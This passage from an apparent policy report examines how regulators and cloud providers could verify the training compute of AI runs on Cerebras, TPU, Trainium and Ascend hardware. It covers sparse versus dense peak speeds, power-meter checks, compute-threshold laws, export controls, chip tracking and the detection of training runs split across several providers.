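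The model estimate doesn't depend on the chip, so it is useful for unfamiliar hardware, but the verifier normally has to rely on the operator for P and D. The hardware estimate needs much less cooperation from the operator, but the verifier must know much more about the machine. Comparing the two estimates can expose a false declaration or a wrong assumption. For example, the model estimate for the 70-billion-weight Jais model is about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. At a peak of 7.5 petaFLOP/s each, 64 CS-2s would need at least 22 days to train it. If the operator declared such a run but the machines had been busy for only ten days, the declaration or the assumed peak would be wrong.

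On a Cerebras cluster, the verifier might also be able to check part of the model estimate. Every wafer receives all the weights twice per training step, so the bytes arriving per step indicate the parameter count P, provided the software does not split the batch and send the weights more often. The step cadence gives the number of steps. The operator would then have to supply only the number of tokens per batch. This follows from the design, but nobody seems to have tried it.

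### What "125 petaFLOP/s" counts

Cerebras (2024) announced a peak of 125 petaFLOP/s for its third-generation wafer, the WSE-3, and in the same press release described the wafer as twice as fast as the WSE-2. Gwennap and the technical report on *Cerebras-GPT* both put the WSE-2 at 7.5 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so doubling its speed would give 15 petaFLOP/s, about an eighth of the announced peak.

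The larger figure assumes that most of the numbers are zero, so the cores can skip most multiplications. If seven out of eight multiplications involve a zero, the machine can finish up to eight times as fast, and the maker can advertise a speed that counts all eight. Engineers call this a sparse figure, as opposed to a dense figure, which counts only the operations the chip performs. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* identifies the 125 petaFLOP/s as sparse 16-bit speed and notes that Cerebras has published no dense equivalent.

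Outsiders therefore have to divide the 125 petaFLOP/s figure by a multiple for sparsity, and they disagree about its size. xpu.pub's *Cerebras WSE-3 Targets the Biggest AI Models with Twice WSE-2's FP16 Performance* (2024) puts it at ten, which gives 12.5 petaFLOP/s. Xie and colleagues think Cerebras used ten for the WSE-2 and eight for the WSE-3, which gives the 15.6 petaFLOP/s mentioned earlier. Their figure fits better with the claim that the new wafer is twice as fast as the old one. The two estimates differ by 25%, which is small compared with the error from using 125 petaFLOP/s.

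Kundu and colleagues compare a sparse figure for the Cerebras CS-3 with a dense one for the H100. They credit a rack of two CS-3s with 250 petaFLOP/s of 16-bit arithmetic and a rack of 32 H100s with 32 petaFLOP/s, a 7.8-fold advantage for Cerebras. At the CS-3's dense rate of 15.6 petaFLOP/s per machine, the two racks are about equal.

Cerebras' *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* gives 250 petaFLOP/s for each CS-4 wafer, which a footnote in StorageReview's *Cerebras CS-4* identifies as sparse 16-bit speed. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* puts the dense speed at 25 petaFLOP/s. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, explain that the CS-4 uses the same WSE-3 silicon as the CS-3 but runs it at twice the clock speed, so an inspector who identifies the chip still does not know its peak speed. Counting machines can also mislead, because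 a CS-3 contains one wafer and a CS-4 contains three. One CS-4 therefore has about six times the peak speed of one CS-3.

### How long a thousand machines need

Suppose an operator trains a model on 1,000 CS-3s and the verifier assumes a utilisation of 40%. With the advertised peak, the cluster performs

1,000 × 0.4 × 1.25 × 10^17 = 5 × 10^19 FLOP per second

and reaches 10^26 FLOP after two million seconds, or 23 days. At a tenth of that speed it needs 231 days.

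| Peak assumed per machine | What the figure assumes | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 125 petaFLOP/s | Advertised speed, zeros skipped | 23 days |
| 15.6 petaFLOP/s | One eighth of the advertised speed | 185 days |
| 12.5 petaFLOP/s | One tenth of the advertised speed | 231 days |

A verifier who used the first row would accuse the operator of crossing the threshold when the run had used little more than a tenth of the threshold compute. A verifier could also underestimate the compute. If the thousand machines were CS-4s and the verifier mistook them for CS-3s with a dense peak of 12.5 petaFLOP/s, the run could reach the threshold in 39 days instead of the 231 the verifier expected.

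A verifier does not need to estimate utilisation if it only wants to confirm that an operator stayed below a threshold of 10^26 operations. No machine exceeds its peak, so 1,000 CS-3s, each with a dense peak of 15.6 petaFLOP/s, need at least 74 days to perform that many operations, and any shorter run is below the threshold. This holds only if the rule counts operations that the machine performs. If the rule also counts skipped multiplications, the verifier has to use the sparse peak, which shortens the period to nine days.

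### Utilisation depends on the peak

*DABench-LLM* reports speeds of 327 to 338 teraFLOP/s (a teraFLOP is 10^12 operations) for training small language models on a single WSE-2. It gives the efficiency as about 20%, which would imply a peak of about 1.7 petaFLOP/s. Against a peak of 7.5 petaFLOP/s, the efficiency is only about 4.5%. The result is also an approximation based on partial data available when the software compiled the job. In the same tests, the best efficiencies were 18% on SambaNova's chip and 41% on Graphcore's.

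These percentages are a poor guide to a large cluster, because the models were far smaller than those that thresholds target, but they do show how the hardware estimate goes wrong. The estimate multiplies the peak by the utilisation to get the speed that the machine sustains. If someone measures 338 teraFLOP/s and divides by the wrong peak, the utilisation is wrong, but multiplying it by the same peak still gives the right speed. The error comes from combining a utilisation from one source with a peak from another, for example by applying 40%, a plausible value for a well-run GPU cluster, to a sparse peak.

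A better method is to measure each machine's sustained speed during an inspection, without using either number. The operator trains a model of known size for an hour, and the verifier counts the tokens processed. Each machine's sustained speed, in operations per second, is six times the number of weights times the tokens processed per second, divided by the number of machines. The test should use a model and a cluster of roughly the declared size, since the size of each affects efficiency.

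### Number formats

A chip's peak speed also depends on how many bits it uses for each number. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites NVIDIA data showing that an A100 can perform 19.5 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers with its ordinary cores, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers with its matrix units, and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, which is 32 times the 32-bit rate. For the WSE-3, xpu.pub estimates that 32-bit arithmetic runs at a quarter of the 16-bit speed, and reports that Cerebras did not disclose any support for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

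The number format doesn't affect the estimate based on the model, since a model needs as many multiplications in 8 bits as in 16. But a verifier who assumes 16-bit arithmetic on an A100 that is using 8-bit integers could underestimate the chip's peak speed by half. Real programs may gain less from 8-bit arithmetic than the 100% implied by the data sheet. The researchers measured 247 trillion operations a second for multiplications in 16 bits and 308 trillion in 8 bits, a gain of 25%.

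Thresholds that count every operation equally treat an 8-bit multiplication like a 32-bit one. The former United States reporting rule did so explicitly by covering "integer or floating-point operations". This is simple to apply, but it makes a total in FLOP a poor measure of how much silicon or electricity a run used.

### Operations executed and operations required

The model estimate counts the operations that training requires, but the machine may execute more. When memory is short, software may recalculate results of the forward pass instead of storing them, as on a Cerebras cluster. Repeating the whole forward pass raises the count from six operations per weight and token to eight, a third more, without changing the trained model. Repeating steps after a failure also adds to the executed total.

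Hardware that skips zeros may execute fewer operations than the formula gives. *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* (2024) describes training on the CS-3 with many weights fixed at zero, which lowers the theoretical number of operations and speeds up training. If half the weights are zero and P counts every weight, 6 × P × D is about twice the number of operations the CS-3 executes. A GPU that multiplies by the zeros would execute the full number, so the same run could be above a threshold on GPUs and below it on the CS-3.

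A rule can settle this by stating whether it counts executed or required operations. I think it should define the required number for comparing runs on different machines, because only that number stays the same however the software uses memory. The verifier has to measure utilisation with whichever count the rule uses. For example, a cluster that executes operations at 53% of its peak but repeats every forward pass completes required operations at only 40% of peak.

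### Energy as a check

Every operation costs energy, so a power meter should offer a check that doesn't depend on data sheets or declarations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, a preprint by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, tests how good a check it is. Over any period, the energy that a chip uses is

E = r × C + E₀

where r is the average energy cost of one operation, C the number of operations and E₀ the overhead, which covers leakage, cooling and circuits that draw power whether or not the chip computes. The meter gives E, and the verifier wants C. Each value of r and E₀ that the verifier cannot rule out gives a different answer.

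The energy used per operation varies for physical reasons. Wider number formats need larger circuits, which use more energy. Transistors use energy mainly when they switch, so multiplying by zeros uses less than multiplying by numbers whose bits keep changing. Fetching data from distant memory uses more energy than fetching it from nearby. The energy of each switch also grows with the square of the supply voltage. A faster clock alone does not change the energy per operation, because it raises power and the number of operations together, but chips usually need a higher voltage to run faster, and this increases the energy per operation.

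The researchers measured r on an A100 by multiplying 2,048-by-2,048 matrices, for which the operation count is known exactly. They tried 60 combinations of format, data and memory use. Operations on 8-bit integers that were all zero used the least energy, at 0.79 picojoules each (a picojoule is 10^-12 joules), and operations on 32-bit numbers with constantly changing bits used the most, at 19.5 picojoules. One joule can therefore power anywhere from about 50 billion to 1.3 trillion operations.

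Format accounted for most of this, with a factor of 13.5. Data contributed a factor of 1.9 and memory use only 4%, although the researchers expect memory to matter more in workloads that reuse data less. The computing centre did not let them fix the clock speed, so they could not vary the voltage and assume a factor of about 1.5 for it.

#### How much work the meter cannot exclude

The paper expresses this uncertainty as β, the undeclared work that an energy reading cannot exclude, as a share of what the machine could do at peak speed in the declared format over the same period. It assumes that the declared work really ran, in the declared format, and that the meter is perfect. Then

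β = min [ (h × (r_high − r_low) + ΔP₀ / F) / r_min , (1 − h) × γ ]

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses, and r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible values for the energy per operation of that work. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in the overhead power, and F is the peak speed in the declared format. The first expression is the energy that the verifier cannot account for, divided by r_min, the lowest energy per undeclared operation. The second is a limit on time, because undeclared work has to fit into the leftover capacity. The factor γ allows for undeclared work in a format that runs faster than the declared one.

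For 16-bit work on the A100, r ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The chip's idle power was between 63 and 96 watts, depending on what it had just been doing, and allowing for meter error widened the uncertainty to 41 watts. Each added operation used at least 0.51 picojoules. With γ = 2 for 8-bit integers, the two limits meet when the declared work uses 42% of the machine's capacity. At that point β is 1.16, which means that in the worst case a power reading cannot rule out undeclared work equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity. β can exceed one because 8-bit operations have twice the peak speed of 16-bit ones.

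The figure of 1.16 is a cautious upper limit because it assumes the least favourable value for every uncertain quantity, a combination that may never occur in a real run. It falls to 0.91 with the speeds that the researchers' own programs reached, and to 0.66 if the verifier can assume that undeclared work also uses 16 bits. Real pairs of runs that the energy test could not separate differed by up to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst-case uncertainty is therefore somewhere between 0.41 and 1.16, which is too wide to determine much from a meter alone.

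More information narrows it, as the following table shows. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above.

| What the verifier adds to the meter | Work it cannot exclude, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| Confirmation of the declared number format | 1.16 |
| The cost of the declared work, measured by running it again | 0.34 |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much as two measured language-model configurations | 0.071 |
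| Overhead is that of a chip already at work, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The lowest figure is encouraging, but it depends on conditions that a verifier could not meet today. Rerunning the declared work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed the operator used, and no method of measuring clock speed independently is ready for use. Without that measurement, the figure stays at about one. The third row is an assumption about the undeclared work rather than a check. The researchers measured int8 versions of one layer from Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion weights, and found that they used 2.54 and 3.21 picojoules per operation, at least five times the hardware's minimum. They do not claim that all useful work uses this much energy.

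Overhead makes up about 70% of the remaining 0.059, and a trusted reading of the overhead could cut the total to 0.03. These results are all for a single chip. The paper gives no equivalent for a facility, where the declared work may be spread unevenly over thousands of devices that share cooling and power supplies.

Dividing a machine's rated power by its peak speed gives its energy per operation, which can still reveal a gross error in the hardware estimate. The ratings that Kundu and colleagues list give 1.3 picojoules for the H100 rack in 16-bit arithmetic. A CS-3 at 23 kilowatts and 125 petaFLOP/s would use 0.18 picojoules, less than even the A100 uses for adding multiplications by zero in 8 bits. With a peak of 15.6 petaFLOP/s, the CS-3 would use 1.5 picojoules, close to the H100. This does not prove that the lower peak is correct, but a verifier who sees a seven-fold advantage in energy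 should look for the footnote about zeros.

### What to measure on each accelerator

The A100's energy figures cannot be used for a TPU or a wafer-scale engine. The verifier would first need the chip's dense speed in every format it supports. It can find a practical value by timing large matrix multiplications, as on the A100. This matters most for the WSE-3, whose maker does not publish a dense speed. The verifier would also need the sustained speed of a real training run on a cluster.

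The effect of zeros needs a separate test. On the A100, data changed the energy used per operation by a factor of about two, but the chip still performed every multiplication. Zhang and colleagues describe how a Cerebras core skips some multiplications when the data contains zeros, so zeros can change the energy, the running time and the number of operations at once. The verifier could repeat one multiplication with different shares of zeros and record all three. *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* reports a similar test for speed, comparing the realised gain with the theoretical one for matrices of about 12,000 by 12,000 on a CS-3.

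The estimate of energy per operation has to cover the number formats, data and voltages that the operator can use. A new system built around an old chip also needs new measurements. For example, Xie and colleagues put a CS-4 rack with three wafers at 125 to 135 kilowatts, or 42 to 45 kilowatts per wafer, compared with 23 kilowatts for a CS-3, although both systems use the WSE-3.

Overhead depends on whether the meter measures a CS-3's whole cabinet or only the wafer. The verifier should record idle power in several states, because the A100's idle power varied by half depending on its recent work.

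Finally, the verifier has to know how much machines of the same model differ. The 0.34 in the table assumes that a rerun on the verifier's own hardware gives the energy figure to within 0.05 picojoules. The A100s agreed to within 2 to 3%, which is close enough. If the verifier's machine came from a different maker than the original and the gap were 0.2 picojoules, the 0.34 would rise to about 0.54. A verifier that owns only GPUs would therefore learn much less from rerunning a job declared on a wafer-scale engine than one that could rerun it on another wafer-scale engine.

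## Who can take the measurements, and which rules apply

All the data a verifier uses, from rental records to the current in a supply cable, has to come from someone with access to the data centre. For rented GPUs, this is usually a cloud provider with many customers. Most other accelerators run in data centres owned by the company that designed the chip, and Google also trains its own models in its data centres.

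### Cloud providers as record keepers and verifiers

Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to banks, which keep records of transactions, check who their customers are and report suspicious transfers. As record keepers, providers would store information they mostly already hold, such as who rented which machines and for how long. After an accident, a regulator could use these records to find out who had trained the model involved. As verifiers, providers would also check what customers tell them, for example that a cluster trained several small models rather than one large one. They would report a customer only when they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, so most measurements would never reach the government.

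The scheme covers TPUs as well as GPUs, but each provider has to build its own classifier. The provider would list the hardware configurations that could train a frontier model efficiently, collect labelled recordings on each, and test whether one classifier works for all of them. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware pool their recordings. This would work well for NVIDIA's GPUs, because many clouds rent them out, but Google would have few other providers to pool TPU recordings with. Google is also the company best able to build a TPU classifier, and that classifier would detect Google's own training more often than anyone else's.

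A bank is useful to a regulator because it gains little from lying for a customer and could lose its licence. A cloud provider is in a similar position if it has many customers and no stake in their models. If it has invested in the developer, it has a motive to collude, much as an in-house provider does. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between cloud providers and AI developers, though its concern was competition. Heim and colleagues would also apply the rules to a developer that owns its data centres, so that it could not avoid them by calling its computing internal.

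### When the provider also makes the chip

Google's own training runs are the hardest to verify. Google can read every counter and install any sensor, but no other company could contradict its report. Verification is easier when Google rents TPUs to another developer, because Google controls the host machines and the customer controls the model.

Amazon designs Trainium chips and supplies them through its cloud to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Both companies would have to agree to submit a false report, and employees of either could expose it. But Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Heim and colleagues cite the two companies as an example of close financial ties between a developer and its provider. Amazon also benefits if a well-known developer succeeds with its chips.

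Cerebras sells some of its machines and runs others itself. A buyer controls both the readings and the building, as Argonne does with its CS-2s. When Cerebras runs the machines for OpenAI, a separate company takes the readings, which is close to what Heim and colleagues have in mind. However, OpenAI's contract is worth US$10 billion, about twelve years of Cerebras's revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate. Cerebras therefore has a strong reason not to report OpenAI.

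Huawei supplies Ascend chips to operators in China. A Chinese regulator could ask these operators for readings, but a foreign verifier would have little reason to trust those readings. Heim and colleagues point to a 2017 Chinese law that requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. They also note that in 2022 the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to more than 40,000 accounts. Neither country is likely to trust readings from the other's cloud providers, so an agreement between the two countries would need inspectors with their own sensors.

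The table sets out these positions. The entries are inferred from who owns and runs the machines.

| Hardware | Who can read the telemetry | Who could place an off-chip sensor | Who has a reason not to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs training Google's models | Google | Google, or inspectors it admits | Google |
| TPUs rented to another developer | Google, and the customer in part | Google | The customer, and Google if it has a stake in the customer |
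| Trainium used by Anthropic | Amazon, and Anthropic in part | Amazon | Anthropic, and Amazon as its investor |
| Cerebras machines sold to a buyer | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer, if it trains models there |
| Cerebras's own service | Cerebras | Cerebras | The customer, and Cerebras if it depends on that customer |
| Ascend chips in China | The operator | The operator, or inspectors under a treaty | The operator, and the Chinese government towards other states |

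A developer that owns its GPUs is as hard to check as Google. Whether a provider is independent of the developer depends on who owns the hardware. Lack of independence is a bigger problem for other accelerators only because fewer independent companies run them.

Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks and perhaps licences for providers, along with a registry in which chip sales and transfers must be reported. Such a registry would miss a TPU that Google makes for its own use. Ansari describes a registry that would instead follow each chip from the factory to its destruction. Fewer than two dozen plants could make chips with features below 14 nanometres in 2023, which makes this kind of tracking more practical. A regulator could then at least compare the number of TPUs made with the number Google declares.

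### Rules that count operations

The main AI laws with a compute threshold define it in operations, so they apply to a TPU or a wafer-scale engine as written. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", counting those used in later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. Both laws apply to any type of processor and place the duty on the developer, who knows what the machines were doing. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report violations, which matters most where the developer owns the data centre.

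The hard part with unfamiliar hardware is estimating training compute. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 let a developer calculate it from the hardware used or from the model's architecture, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. For a run on CS-3s, calculating from the architecture is safer because it avoids confusion between sparse and dense speeds.

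Nobody outside the company routinely checks a developer's compute figures. Ansari, writing in April 2026, found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on figures that developers reported. None had an independent technical way to confirm that a figure was accurate or that a developer had declared all its relevant runs. The UK has no compute threshold in law, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers.

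The United States came closer to involving cloud providers under Executive Order 14110, which the government rescinded in January 2025. The order required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with links faster than 100 gigabits a second. Under it, the Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers, which providers would have had to recognise first.

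### Rules and bills about the chip

US export controls depend on what a chip could do, regardless of who uses it or why. According to Ansari, they restrict advanced chips in classes 3A090 and 4A090, which are defined by performance thresholds. The October 2023 version multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation, and restricts chips that score 4,800 or more. It uses the dense speed, so the sparse figures Cerebras advertises don't affect the score. An H100 scores about 16,000, and a WSE-3, at 15.6 petaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, scores about 250,000.

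The *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025), a bill before Congress, would add a duty to protect exported chips against smuggling. It defines the products it covers by export class rather than as GPUs. A related amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, extends its own definition to functionally equivalent products. A maker would find it hard to avoid such wording by giving its accelerator an unusual design.

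The bill requires a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. An earlier draft published by the House Rules Committee counts regular audits at the buyer's site as such a mechanism, so the Commerce Department could accept inspections instead of a new circuit. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* to the bill's call for "periodic" audits, because an owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive. The same objection would apply to visits meant to check workloads.

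The most demanding option is for the chip to prove its location. In Ansari's description, a trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Several dozen servers around the world could narrow down the location, at an estimated cost of less than a million dollars over several years. The reply contains no information about the job the chip is running.

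The industry has sent mixed messages about whether chip tracking is feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's interview with Representative Bill Foster. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said that NVIDIA representatives had told him they could do it, though never in writing. NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

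The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it in March, as it reports in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose consent was needed later agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. The June text published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

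According to Eastland, NVIDIA did not wait for the law before announcing that smaller cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where processors are for US government audits. Other chipmakers would need their own software. The bill would also leave large gaps for a verifier interested in training, because it covers only exports and transfers abroad. It would not cover TPUs that stay in the United States or chips that Huawei makes in China.

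None of the rules in force described here requires anyone to classify workloads. A Commerce Department rule of November 2026 may come closest. Eastland describes it as a first step towards keeping Chinese companies away from clusters that could train advanced models. On that description, the rule depends on who the customer is and what the cluster could do, which a provider can establish from identity checks and rental records. Cloud providers therefore have no clear legal reason to build a training detector for any chip.

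### Runs spread over several providers

A developer could stay below a provider's reporting threshold by dividing a run among several companies, as some bank customers split a large payment into small ones. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect this if each sorts its own jobs and shares the results. They expect fewer than ten providers to be capable of frontier training, so only a few companies would have to cooperate.

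If the customer declares a job as training, the provider records it as training. Otherwise, the provider compares the job with three thresholds: the total number of operations, the operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines. A job that reaches all three counts as training, a job that reaches one or two as potentially training, and a job that reaches none as something else. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 at this stage, because several smaller jobs may belong to one run.

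The results from all providers then go into a shared record that identifies customers by code number instead of name. For each customer, a program adds up the flagged jobs that ran one after another. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the combined number of operations or the combined speed is high enough for a frontier run, someone inspects the customer.

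The limit on speed stops a customer from staying below the other limits by training more slowly. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a frontier model would take at least three or four years to train, by which time it would be out of date. For a model that takes 10^26 operations to train, a three-year minimum means a limit of about 10^18 operations a second, the combined peak speed of about 68 CS-3s or 1,060 H100s.

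The scheme has not been tested on real or simulated jobs. The argument for it rests partly on the claim that a customer can add activity to a training job but can't remove the computing that training needs. It also assumes that the parts of a divided run must exchange data. Seferis and Fist concede that the scheme would fail if developers could train the parts of a model almost independently. The experiments they cite used only four servers with eight GPUs each. Ansari cites later work in which companies trained models across continents over ordinary internet connections, but those models had at most 10 billion weights and are still far from the frontier.

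Heim and colleagues give another reason splitting may be difficult. Each new generation of models has typically needed about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep every share below it. This obstacle remains only if regulators raise the threshold as frontier models use more compute.

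#### A provider without a working classifier

The three thresholds need only a rough description of each job, which helps with unfamiliar hardware. A provider can apply them to TPUs or wafer-scale engines without recordings of training, but it has to adjust them. Seferis and Fist base the bandwidth threshold on the connectors of the latest GPUs. The Ethernet links of a CS-3 are much slower, so that threshold would rarely apply to it. The provider also has to use the chip's dense peak speed.

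With these corrections, the provider would find the large jobs but could not tell which were training. Any customer with more than about 68 CS-3s would exceed the speed limit all the time. At 25 kilowatts each, 68 CS-3s draw 1.7 megawatts, and OpenAI has contracted for 750 megawatts. Its inference service would therefore count as potential training every day. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because few companies work at this scale, but an inspector would still have to resolve them by another method, such as a signature check or a recording of the traffic.

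If the provider instead accepted the customer's word that a job was inference, the shared record would miss part of a divided run. Suppose a developer carries out 40% of a 10^26 FLOP run on hardware that nobody can classify, so the other providers report only 6 × 10^25 operations. If the reported part takes 100 days, its speed is still about seven times the limit, so an inspection would follow. But the inspector might conclude that the run was well below the legal threshold. If the whole run took place on that hardware, none of it would appear in the record.

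A regulator should therefore count a large job as potential training until someone shows that it isn't. This rule also gives providers a reason to develop a classifier if they want to spare their customers repeated inspections. It does not help with a company that trains on its own chips and reports on itself, because each entry in the shared record is only as reliable as the provider that made it.

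### A common format for telemetry

A regulator who receives reports from several providers also needs to know that the numbers mean the same thing. Often they don't, even when two makers use the same name for a reading. A vendor-neutral standard would define a short list of readings that every maker and operator must supply in the same way.

The findings on power and traffic suggest what the standard should cover. For power, it would state which parts the meter covers, how accurate the meter is, how often it takes readings and the period over which it averages them. The reading rate and averaging period should at least meet the power tracker's requirements. For traffic, the standard would require a count of the bytes sent in each direction over the links that leave a machine. Each chipmaker would also publish its chips' dense peak speed in every number format.

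With a common reporting format, researchers could test one detector on several kinds of hardware without first working out what each reading measures, and smaller providers could share tools. Heim and colleagues argue that standard reports are essential for checks across providers, since a developer could otherwise exploit the differences between them. A detector built on GPUs might still fail on a Cerebras cluster, because a common format would not make the machines behave alike.

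Some of the necessary standards and rules already exist. Redfish, an industry standard for managing servers, gives many machines a common format for reporting power and temperature. Heim and colleagues also mention an EU directive that requires operators to report energy use, installed power and data traffic for any data centre with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, whatever chips it uses. But operators report only annual totals, from which no one could identify a training step.

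One objection is that new duties could strengthen the companies that already dominate the market, because only large providers can spread the cost over many machines. Heim and colleagues suggest that standards bodies such as NIST in the United States support free measurement software. The cost also depends on how much the standard requires. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Rack meters and byte counts would avoid that wait.

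Trade secrets are a more serious concern, because readings good enough to identify training also reveal facts about the model. The byte counts that help a verifier estimate the size of a Cerebras run would be just as useful to a competitor. The provider could keep the detailed readings and pass on only the classification, or release the readings when there are grounds for suspicion. That protects a customer from the regulator and rivals, but a Google customer would still have to trust Google, which competes with it.

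Customer privacy is a fairly small problem for training, because the customers concerned are a few large companies and, as Heim and colleagues note, European data protection law mainly protects individuals. Reporting across borders could still face legal challenges, since the European Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers report to the government of the customer's own country, which could then share what the agreement allows.

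Collecting the readings in one place also creates a security risk. A database showing where the largest training runs are and how far they have progressed would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. The shared record for divided runs needs only a few numbers per job, and providers could keep everything else locally and delete it after a fixed period.

These objections are reasons to keep the standard narrow and apply it only to large sites. The EU's 500-kilowatt threshold would be a convenient starting point because it corresponds to about 20 CS-3s. Operators of sites above it could record rack power twice a second and keep the data for inspectors. Where the operator also makes the chips and trains the models, someone else would have to own the meters.
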